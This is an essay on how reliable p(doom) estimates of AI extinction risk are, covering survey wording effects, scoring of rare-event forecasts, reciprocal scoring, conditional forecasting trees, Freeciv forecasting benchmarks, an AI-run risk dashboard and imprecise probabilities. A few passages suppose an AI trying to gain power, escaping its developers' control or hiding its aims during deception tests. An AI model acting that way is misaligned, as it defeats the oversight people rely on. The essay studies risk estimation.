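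The estimates vary more with the definition of the event than with the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70%, so their low figures for extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The University of Queensland (2026) described a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. That survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Somebody who heard only "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could not tell whether it referred to that survey or to the panel's 10% chance, under rapid progress, that AI will cause the death of a tenth of humanity.

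Panellists disagree with each other, and they are also uncertain about their own forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all the panel's questions to disagreement between experts, and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. That result covers many kinds of question about AI, so it doesn't directly give the margin of error on a p(doom).

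### Rewording the question for AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They randomly gave participants one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
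|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, even though the event in the second row can't be more likely. If people lose control of AI and die out, then AI advances have caused their extinction. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question, but the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller survey in 2022 had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to imagine.

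The medians overstate the effect. People often answer 5% or 10% and seldom anything in between, so a small change in opinion can double the median. The share of participants who gave at least 10% varied only from 41% to 51% across the three versions, and the means differed by less than the medians did.

Participants also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among several kinds of outcome, and gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. That is about half the averages from the other questions, though it should have been at least as high, since this question assumed very powerful AI and allowed for terrible outcomes other than extinction. Extinction caused by weaker AI could explain a little of the gap, but having to divide 100% among several outcomes seems a more likely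 reason.

The choice of summary matters even more than the wording. The same 1,321 answers can be reported as AI researchers putting the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%. No single figure describes such a group well, and adding a decimal place to give the mean as 16.2% doesn't help.

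A p(doom) with a deadline also depends on when powerful AI will arrive, and researchers' estimates of that date were even more sensitive to wording. They gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. The difference is hard to justify, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Even for the question about tasks, the date was about 17 years away when participants named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away when it was inferred from the chances they gave for certain years. Grace and colleagues conclude that such effects count against treating even the combined answers as an accurate guide.

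### Percentages and "one in X"

The largest change on record came from the general public. For comparison with the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred people online the same questions. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people a list of eight or ten rare events with their known probabilities and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million.

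Rodriguez and Harris asked Karger how to interpret this 600,000-fold fall. He suspects that many people who give a small percentage don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. Both numbers may have meant "very unlikely". In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list and found that several people had been choosing whichever probability was lowest. They may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may have meant that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything on the list.

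The tournament result could be an effect of answering in odds instead of percentages, as readers of the report often describe it, or of the list of rare events. The published comparison doesn't separate the two. The format probably matters to some extent. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", although they are the same. One commenter on the institute's announcement felt that 0.1% sounds low and one in a thousand sounds high. Someone who wants to convey that a risk is tiny may therefore be satisfied with 0.1% when answering in percentages, but say one in a million when answering in odds.

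For p(doom), the main question is whether experts and superforecasters would shift as much. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet run the experiment on them. One of its staff guessed that the effect would be smaller, because most of the experts had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that an effect smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. Even if experts shifted only a thousandfold, their 3% would become about one in 30,000.

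The AI researcher survey is somewhat reassuring, since none of its versions changed the average by much more than a factor of two. But none of them listed rare events for comparison. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, and take this as a sign that further examples would not drastically lower the estimates. This evidence is suggestive at best, because someone can think for a long time about how AI could kill everyone without comparing the chance with that of being struck by lightning.

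A large shift also doesn't show which answer was better. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a death in the United States would be due to a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The right answer was about one in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate by a factor of more than 14 and made it much more accurate. Experiments like this can identify the best way to ask about rare events with known frequencies. It is less certain that the same method would improve an estimate of extinction, because there is no frequency to look up.

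### Asking the same person twice

The clearest test of whether people's p(doom) estimates are steady would be to ask for them twice, a few uneventful weeks apart. Kauk did something similar with AI models, whose answers varied noticeably from one run to the next. When people give two estimates, something has usually happened in between that could explain a change.

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin hosted a discussion at Harvard with Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same question before and after the discussion, which took about an hour. They chose among seven ranges, the lowest two of which were "under 5%" and "5–20%".

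Sixty-one per cent of respondents chose the same range both times, 33% chose a higher one the second time and 7% chose a lower one. People new to the subject changed their answers most often. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it moved up, while 24 of the 32 who had heard a great deal chose the same range again. Among ten self-described experts, eight chose the same range and two moved down.

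The six people who moved down may have found Kestin's counterarguments persuasive, or they may not have had a settled answer. If all six moved only because their answers were unsettled, and such changes go up as often as down, then about 12 of the 35 changes were random. That would mean roughly one person in seven changed range at random within an hour, despite being able to remember the first answer. This figure is rough, and it is little guide to small probabilities, because the median first answer was between 40% and 60%.

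Over longer periods, changes in people's estimates reflect both noise and new information. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the first and eighth waves of the institute's panel. Among experts who answered both, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, so they had good reason to revise their views, and a credence that never changed in 2026 would have been more suspicious than one that did.

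The blogger's p(doom) of 17.42% is a clearer case of instability. It rose fivefold in a year, mostly because the blogger changed methods, so every digit after the first is meaningless.

### Percentage points or powers of ten

A reasonable rule is to round an estimate coarsely enough that a fair rewording of the question would not change it. For AI researchers, the survey suggests allowing for odds about half or double those stated, so "15%" covers about 8% to 26% and "2%" covers about 1% to 4%. Those ranges don't overlap, so someone who says 15% still disagrees with someone who says 2%, but the difference between 15% and 16% is too small to count. People following this rule would need only a few values, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, with smaller values spaced in the same way.

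This allowance comes from group averages, and an individual's estimates may be more or less stable. It also assumes that experts' estimates would not fall as far as the public's did after seeing a list of rare events. If they would, even powers of ten are too precise, and the experts' figures mean little more than "unlikely". That already seems true for the members of the public whose estimates went from 2% to one in 30 million.

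*The Improbability Scale* proposes giving small probabilities entirely in powers of ten, as the negative logarithm of the chance:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

On this scale, 15% is 0.8, 2% is 1.7 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 2.4. One in 30 million is 7.5, close to the 8.1 for winning the Powerball jackpot. The scale shows clearly that 0.38% and one in 30 million are very different opinions, though they differ by less than half a percentage point. But it compresses everything from 10% to 100% into a single unit, so a coin flip and near-certain catastrophe are only 0.3 apart. Odds avoid this because they treat the two ends of the scale alike. Neither can represent the answers of the seven forecasters who said zero, since no number of tenfold steps reaches zero.

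Rounding odds to whole powers of ten would be too coarse for most of the dispute. If the only available odds are 1 to 100, 1 to 10 and 1 to 1, an estimate of 2% rounds to about 1% and one of 15% rounds to about 9%, so they stay distinct. But 5% and 20% both round to about 9%, even though someone whose threshold for a costly precaution is 10% would act on 20% and not on 5%. Steps of about a factor of two fit the researchers' answers better. Tenfold steps are more suitable below 1%, where nobody has shown that forecasters can make finer distinctions.

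Ratios are also the wrong unit for deciding how much to spend. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, while halving a 0.12% risk removes only 0.06. Karger advises anyone using the tournament's figures to run the calculation with both groups' estimates, and to be wary of any policy that looks worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.3%.

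## Testing forecasters on an event that cannot be scored

A steady estimate can still be wrong, and the third step of the objection is that no outcome will ever correct it. Working out how many outcomes it would take to settle a disagreement helps show how much we could learn from them and what better evidence would look like.

### How much one outcome can show

Statisticians compare two forecasts with a likelihood ratio, the probability one forecast gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose two people put the chance of extinction by AI before the end of 2036 at 15% and 2%. If extinction happens, the ratio is 0.15/0.02, which favours the 15% forecast by 7.5 to 1, though there may be nobody left to calculate it. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.98/0.85, which favours the 2% forecast by only 1.15 to 1. It would take about 14 such non-events to offset the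 evidence from one extinction.

Likelihood ratios from independent events multiply, so weak evidence can add up. Suppose there were many separate events comparable to this one, and the same two people gave 15% and 2% to each of them. If 2% were right, the average evidence per event, measured in logarithms so that it can be added, would be

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.85) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.15) ≈ 0.099

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so if 2% were right, about 30 events would on average favour it by 20 to 1. The result would vary a good deal, from about 71 to 1 if none of the 30 events happened to about 8 to 1 if one did. If 15% were right, about 17 events would on average favour it by 20 to 1.

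Telling 15% from 16% by the same standard would take about 7,900 events. That standard is lenient, because an unlucky run could easily leave the wrong figure ahead. The stricter test by Brier score needed about 20,000 events.

Outcomes can't correct a p(doom) for two reasons. The last digit can't realistically be tested, even for ordinary events. The difference between 15% and 2% would be easy to test with a few dozen comparable events, but there is only one.

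### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a long record would not show whether a forecaster estimates small probabilities well. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true chance. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that F would outscore G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

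Those totals assume that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Their scores then differ mostly because of luck, since one of them may have had harder questions or more surprises, and this hides G's small error. If they answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. The rough calculation below, which is not a published result, has them answer the same questions and keeps the other assumptions.

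Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01, and let p be the true chance of an event. When p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all the questions, the gap is

ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

This is tiny, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. They compare it with a variance of about 0.1 in the forecasters' scores. But on the 99% of shared questions where p is at least 1%, F and G give the same figure and get the same score whatever happens. Their scores differ only on the remaining 1%. There, F usually does slightly better because nothing happens, and occasionally G does much better because something does. The variance of the difference between their scores, over all the questions, is about

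ε⁴/3 ≈ 0.0000000033

That is about 30 million times smaller than 0.1. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected gap must be 1.645 times its standard error, which gives

N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000

With the logarithmic score, the average gap and the variance are both about ε²/4, so the number is 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000.

Most of these questions are still wasted, because F and G agree on 99 of every 100. If an organiser chose only questions whose true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the totals would fall a hundredfold.

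| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 100,000,000 |
| Same questions, chances from 0 to 100% | about 81,000 | about 108,000 |
| Same questions, all chances below 1% | about 800 | about 1,100 |

The second and third rows use a normal approximation, which is crude here. Among 800 events with an average chance of 0.5%, only about four will happen, so the result depends on very few events. Correcting for this would raise the totals by roughly a quarter. Real forecasters would also need more questions than F and G, because they don't know the true chances and would make errors besides G's.

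The original totals are more accurate for public track records, since people on forecasting platforms usually choose which questions to answer, and two forecasters may have answered few of the same ones. But the error can still be detected if everyone is given the same questions, and larger errors are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention one forecaster who puts extinction by AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If each kept to the same figure for a series of comparable events, and one in a million was right, the outcomes of about 300 events would favour it by 20 to 1.

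They are right that the logarithmic score gives a larger penalty for the opposite error. Someone who gives no chance at all to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But suppose you think a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. You get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it isn't inflated, because about 0.5% of such events would happen.

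The part of their argument that still holds is that suitable events are hard to find. Forecasts of a thousand unlikely election results would show how well someone estimates small probabilities in politics. To bear on p(doom), the events would have to be unlikely, resolve soon and depend on the same kind of understanding as a forecast about superintelligence. Nobody has such a list. Even on ordinary questions, it took around 100 questions and nine months to tell skill from luck reliably, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes.

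### Paying people to predict each other

In their paper on improving judgments of existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose scoring people partly by how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The main method, reciprocal scoring, comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person makes a forecast, and the organiser pays them more the closer it is to the other group's median forecast, without having to wait for the event.

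Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing might settle on an answer that takes little effort. Suppose three forecasters will win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero, or all copy a figure from a quick search. But if two of them know that the third always researches the question thoroughly, they can win only by matching that person's answer, and the best way to do so is to research it themselves.

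Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which each forecaster tries to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the person's forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is everyone's average forecast. α is how much the person cares about being right, π is the prize for agreeing with the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort. Research gives each person an estimate of θ, and more effort makes it more precise. Since other people's estimates are also centred on the truth, a person's estimate is their best guess at both the truth and the average. They therefore report it honestly, and a larger prize makes them work harder.

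The method's main weakness is its assumption that estimates are "centred on the truth". If everyone has read the same misleading articles, their estimates will be centred on θ plus some shared error. Each person's own estimate is still the best guess at the average, so they report it and collect the same prize regardless of the size of the shared error.

Two studies show the strength and weakness of reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In the first, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They told the first that prizes would depend on accuracy, the second that prizes would depend on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide the winners. On the main measure, the researchers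 detected no difference in accuracy between the first two groups, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against the outcome. So predicting a good panel can motivate people about as well as predicting the outcome. But superforecasters had useful data on these questions, and their forecasts were better than any other group's on the main measure.

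The second study, in August 2020, asked two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt, so researchers can get little more than this agreement from the method. Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the small benefit the teams expected from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

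Both teams could be wrong at the same time. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died by late September. A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have lost money under reciprocal scoring. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

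The 2022 tournament on existential risk also used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works there, because they don't expect more effort to bring anyone closer to the true risk of extinction. They add that the published medians now give future participants an easy way to predict each other. Someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% may score well without thinking about AI, and estimates could converge because people copy the published figures.

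Reciprocal scoring also runs into difficulty when a subject has two camps. If superforecasters predict other superforecasters' answers and AI experts predict other AI experts' answers, one group can earn its prizes with 0.38% and the other with 3%. The method can show that people took a question seriously and understand what their peers believe. It can't show whether 2% or 15% is more accurate, because a well-informed group could settle on either.

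### Events that would change people's minds

Another approach is to find earlier events that bear on the final one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

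These answers must fit together. Suppose Ben puts extinction at 2% and gives a 10% chance to some warning event by 2030. If the event would raise his estimate to 11%, its absence should lower it to 1%:

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

A question is informative if people expect its answer to change their forecasts a lot. A question about an event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen has little value, and so does one about a likely event that would change nobody's mind. By this measure, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

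One of the best questions asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Another asked whether developers would have to disable an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it had tried to gain power. The best of all asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. But the superforecasters' answers gave it an average of only 6.3% of the greatest possible value, and no platform question reached 0.3%. These values are rough because they come from eight forecasters answering quickly about unlikely events.

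The resolution of a warning event scores only part of a p(doom). Suppose Anna also gives the event a 10% chance, but would put extinction at 60% if it happened and 10% if it didn't:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

Anna and Ben disagree by 13 percentage points about the probability of extinction, but they will get the same score in 2030 because they gave the event being scored the same chance. They disagree only about what that event would imply about extinction. If they had disagreed about how likely the event was, the outcome would count in favour of one of them, but only as a judge of AI progress or politics.

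Forecasters who answer questions like these still commit themselves to a particular update. If the event happens and Ben stays at 2% instead of moving to 11%, he has broken his own rule, and others can ask him why. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. A forecaster who passes that check has a p(doom) that responds consistently to evidence, which answers the suspicion that the figure is only a mood. Passing doesn't show that the forecaster moved to the right figure, such as 11% in Ben's case.

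### Smaller disasters

AI can also cause smaller harms, which people would survive to score. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about catastrophes and about smaller harms, such as losses from cybercrime. Researchers could ask about many unlikely harms of this kind in different countries, industries and months. These questions are the most natural source of the thousand or so unlikely events that could expose a forecaster like G.

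These events wouldn't be independent, however. A single new model could make cyberattacks easier everywhere in the same month. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had a correlation of only 0.01 from one question to another, 1,000 questions would be worth about 91 independent ones:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 91

Asteroid researchers use frequent small impacts to estimate the rate of large ones, and someone might try the same with harm from AI. An accident that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, is 16 million times deadlier than one that kills 50. The larger accident would be about 2,700 times rarer than the smaller if each tenfold rise in deaths made accidents three times rarer, and about 108,000 times rarer if each rise made them five times rarer. These estimates differ by a factor of about 40, while 15% and 2% differ by a factor of 7.5, and it would take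 a long record of serious accidents to tell which estimate was right.

It is also unclear whether one curve covers both small AI accidents and catastrophe. People with a high p(doom) mostly fear a superintelligent system that works against them on purpose. A faulty medical program that kills 50 patients isn't a small version of that, the way a small asteroid is a small version of a large one. A good record of forecasting AI accidents would show that a forecaster understands how companies deploy AI and how institutions respond when it fails. That is relevant to p(doom), but the forecaster could still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

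### Worlds that can be run again

A computer game can supply the repeated events that history doesn't. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and gave forecasters a written report on the state of the world, then asked them questions such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. They then continued the game and scored the answers immediately.

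They also propose running the same game world many times with different random numbers, and scoring a forecast against how often the event happened. This would remove the basic obstacle to testing a single forecast. If a civilisation collapses in 15% of the reruns, then 15% was the right figure for that world. Separating 15% from 16% takes 7,900 comparable events, which a researcher could get by running one game 7,900 times. Disasters that are rare in history can be common enough in a large set of games to test how people and AI systems handle small probabilities.

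Researchers can also use a saved game to test claims about causes, by copying it, changing one thing and playing both versions. In two trials they gave a civilisation 500 gold or changed its government to a republic. Alexander explains why ordinary forecasts can't be tested this way. If a party wins an election because the economy is already bad, a poor economy afterwards doesn't show that electing the party was a mistake. A p(doom) meant to guide policy has the same problem, since it has to include some view of what would happen if governments acted differently.

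AI models have not done very well at this so far. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 475 Freeciv worlds. Most predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but were poor at predicting its size. On the standard worlds, nine of the 11 did clearly worse than a forecaster who assumed that the changes had no effect. The models also altered their forecasts as much after meaningless changes as after real ones. If this carries over to the real world, a model may be right that a policy would reduce the risk from AI but badly wrong about how much.

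It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting Freeciv games carries over to the real world. Lee and colleagues found a moderate correlation, 0.43, between models' scores in Freeciv and on real-world questions. But they caution that the game has fixed rules and programmed opponents, so skill at predicting it may not transfer to a world with adaptive, human-like adversaries. An AI that could defeat humanity would be a more adaptive adversary than any in history. Success in Freeciv could show that a forecaster's 2% and 15% mean different things when the causes are like those in the game, but it would give no information about how a superintelligence would behave.

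### A risk dashboard with decimals

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the risks from AI. The dashboard began with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which the institute picked for their high scores on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week, and each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short explanation with its probabilities.

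The dashboard reports the median of the four estimates. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, with AI as its immediate cause, the first published figures were:

| Period | AI models | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The dashboard also covers smaller harms, such as cyberattacks and incidents involving misaligned AI. The thresholds for these harms combine deaths, illness and economic damage, so 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could pass the threshold, so quoting these forecasts as probabilities of deaths misreads them.

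Some of the decimals are there only because small percentages can't be written without them. Rounded to a whole percentage, 0.47% becomes zero, and 0.01% has only one meaningful digit despite its two decimal places. A fairer test is whether "0.47%" is better than "about 0.5%", and "12.3%" better than "about 12%".

The spread between the models suggests that it isn't. For 2050, their estimates ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of 6% is the average of the middle two estimates, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and one gave a much lower figure. If the institute had replaced GPT-6 Astra with another model that agreed with Opus 5, the median would have fallen to between 3% and 3.75%. Changing one model can therefore nearly halve the headline figure, while the difference between 0.47% and 0.5% is only 6%.

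A model may also give a different answer when asked again. In Kauk's study of 241 models, which used a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the reliability of a single answer was 0.54, meaning that nearly half of the variation in single answers came from differences between runs of the same model. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85, and by the usual formula about 84 runs would raise it to 0.99. The institute could therefore make its decimals repeatable by asking more often. But repeating a question removes only random error, so if a model is consistently wrong, its average will be stable but still wrong.

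The case for giving the models' forecasts any weight rests on their record on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of real-world questions in July 2026. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by so little that the result was effectively a tie. But neither the models nor the superforecasters have a record on anything resembling extinction.

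Choosing the most capable models may not help with this kind of question. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) examines forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic. In the strategy game Freeciv, more capable models did better over short periods but worse over the longest ones, because they put too much weight on continued growth. The same pattern appeared in data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. One model forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end it, but still extrapolated the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

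When Merrill and colleagues scored yes-or-no forecasts from the Freeciv games, the more capable models looked better, so a good record on such questions can hide this weakness. The dashboard collects probabilities of events rather than forecasts of growing quantities, so the finding may not apply to it directly. But a forecast of AI catastrophe depends heavily on whether rapid AI progress will continue, and the models did poorly on that kind of judgment.

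Agreement among the four models is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters. Two companies made all of them, they were probably trained on much of the same text, and all can look up human experts' published estimates online. As with the two Covid-19 teams, an error they shared would not show up in the spread of their estimates.

The extra digits could still be useful for tracking changes. If the same models were asked many times in the same way, and their estimate rose from 0.47% to 0.60% after some event, the change would show how the news had affected their forecasts, even if both figures were far from correct. The institute already makes a similar comparison. When each model assumed that AI would progress faster than it expected over the next six months, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But the dashboard is designed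 to use the leading models, so the models will change as companies release new ones. A small change in the median could then result from adding a different model, and readers would need the separate estimates to know whether it had.

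## One number, a range, or a number with its firmness stated

A speaker who worries about false precision but doesn't want to go back to purely verbal estimates can give a range, such as "2% to 15%", or give one figure and say how easily it might change. The choice depends partly on whether someone with poor evidence should hold a single probability at all, which philosophers have debated mostly using examples about coins and bets.

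### Beliefs that no single number fits

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A probability of 54% that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better than one of 18% or 91%. More thought or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't seem to favour any one figure.

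Many philosophers conclude that you should have an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of probabilities rather than one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise probability for every claim and revises it in the usual way when evidence arrives. You hold an opinion only where the members agree. If their probabilities for extinction by AI range from 2% to 15%, you think extinction is less likely than a fair coin landing heads, but you have no opinion on whether it is more or less likely than rolling a one on a ten-sided die, or equally likely.

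The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of this view, compares two coins. One has landed heads about half the time in a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and it may be biased to any degree. A person limited to single probabilities will probably say 50% for both. Joyce thinks the evidence about the untested coin is too thin to justify a single number, so the right credence in heads is the whole range from 0 to 100%. Knight and Keynes refused to calculate the chances of unprecedented events for a similar reason, but a set of probabilities lets people reason about such events without choosing a single number.

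In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly. Clifton infers that they already accept some imprecision, and that the only dispute is over how much. A commenter replies that 0.5 is a single number too, and that the longer figure sounds silly because it implies far more resilience than a guess about the weather could have. This reply explains why nobody should say "0.50496847", but it doesn't show that the friend's belief has a value that exact.

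### Two bets against a range

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on a range. His example uses a range of 10% to 80%, but the argument works equally well for 2% to 15%. Suppose someone tells you they will offer you two bets, one right after the other, on a question that will be settled, such as whether an AI company will admit by the end of next year that a model escaped its control.

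| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain at 2% | Expected gain at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $90 | win $10 | $8 | −$5 |
| Bet B | win $95 | lose $5 | −$3 | $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | $5 | $5 |

Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one bet, since A is worth taking below 10% and B above 5%. If your credence is the whole range from 2% to 15%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so it seems reasonable to refuse A and then to refuse B. You would then leave with nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed you $5.

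You could avoid this by betting as if your credence were the midpoint, 8.5%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence can't fix a probability, it is odd for it to fix the price of a bet to the cent. Alternatively, refusing A might commit you to the part of your range above 10%, and so lead you to accept B. But refusing a bet gives you no new evidence about AI. Elga compares changing your credence this way to becoming confident that it will rain because you have put on a rain poncho.

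You might also say that refusing either bet is reasonable but refusing both is not. Elga replies that B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered you A first, so someone who cares only about money should treat B the same way in both cases.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answer that this rule gives strange results in other cases, and that a legitimate rule may permit refusing both. The encyclopedia adds that even if every decision rule had faults, that wouldn't show that the imprecise belief was wrong.

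Every committee member prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so the loss arises only when you judge the bets one at a time. Governments often judge proposals that way. A minister might reject a subsidy for AI because the risk could be 15%, then reject a safety rule because the risk could be 2%, even if adopting both would have been better at any risk in the range. Elga's argument gives officials who use ranges a good reason to compare packages of policies, but it doesn't show that they need a single p(doom).

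### News that widens a range

The philosopher Roger White raised a different problem in 2010. Suppose you know nothing about some claim, and your committee's probabilities for it run from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true takes a fair coin and paints over its markings so you can't tell which side is heads. The friend then writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other answer on the tails side, and tosses the coin. It lands with "true" facing up.

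Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads runs from 10% to 90%. It would have the same range if "false" had come up. You knew in advance that looking at the coin would replace a definite credence with a very wide one, whatever you saw. Philosophers call this widening dilation, and White considers it a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences.

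The usual reply is that each committee member has reasoned correctly. A member who is 90% sure of the claim should take "true" as strong evidence of heads, and one who thinks the claim is probably false should take it as evidence of tails. Several people with those precise opinions would also disagree about the coin afterwards, and none of them would have made a mistake. The range is the same whichever word comes up, but the beliefs behind it differ, because the members who lean towards heads after "true" lean towards tails after "false".

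News about AI could have a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose a new model passes every test for deception. A committee member who trusts the tests might move from 2% to 1%, while one who suspects that capable models hide their aims during tests might move from 15% to 18%. The range would widen, which seems fair when people can interpret the evidence in opposite ways.

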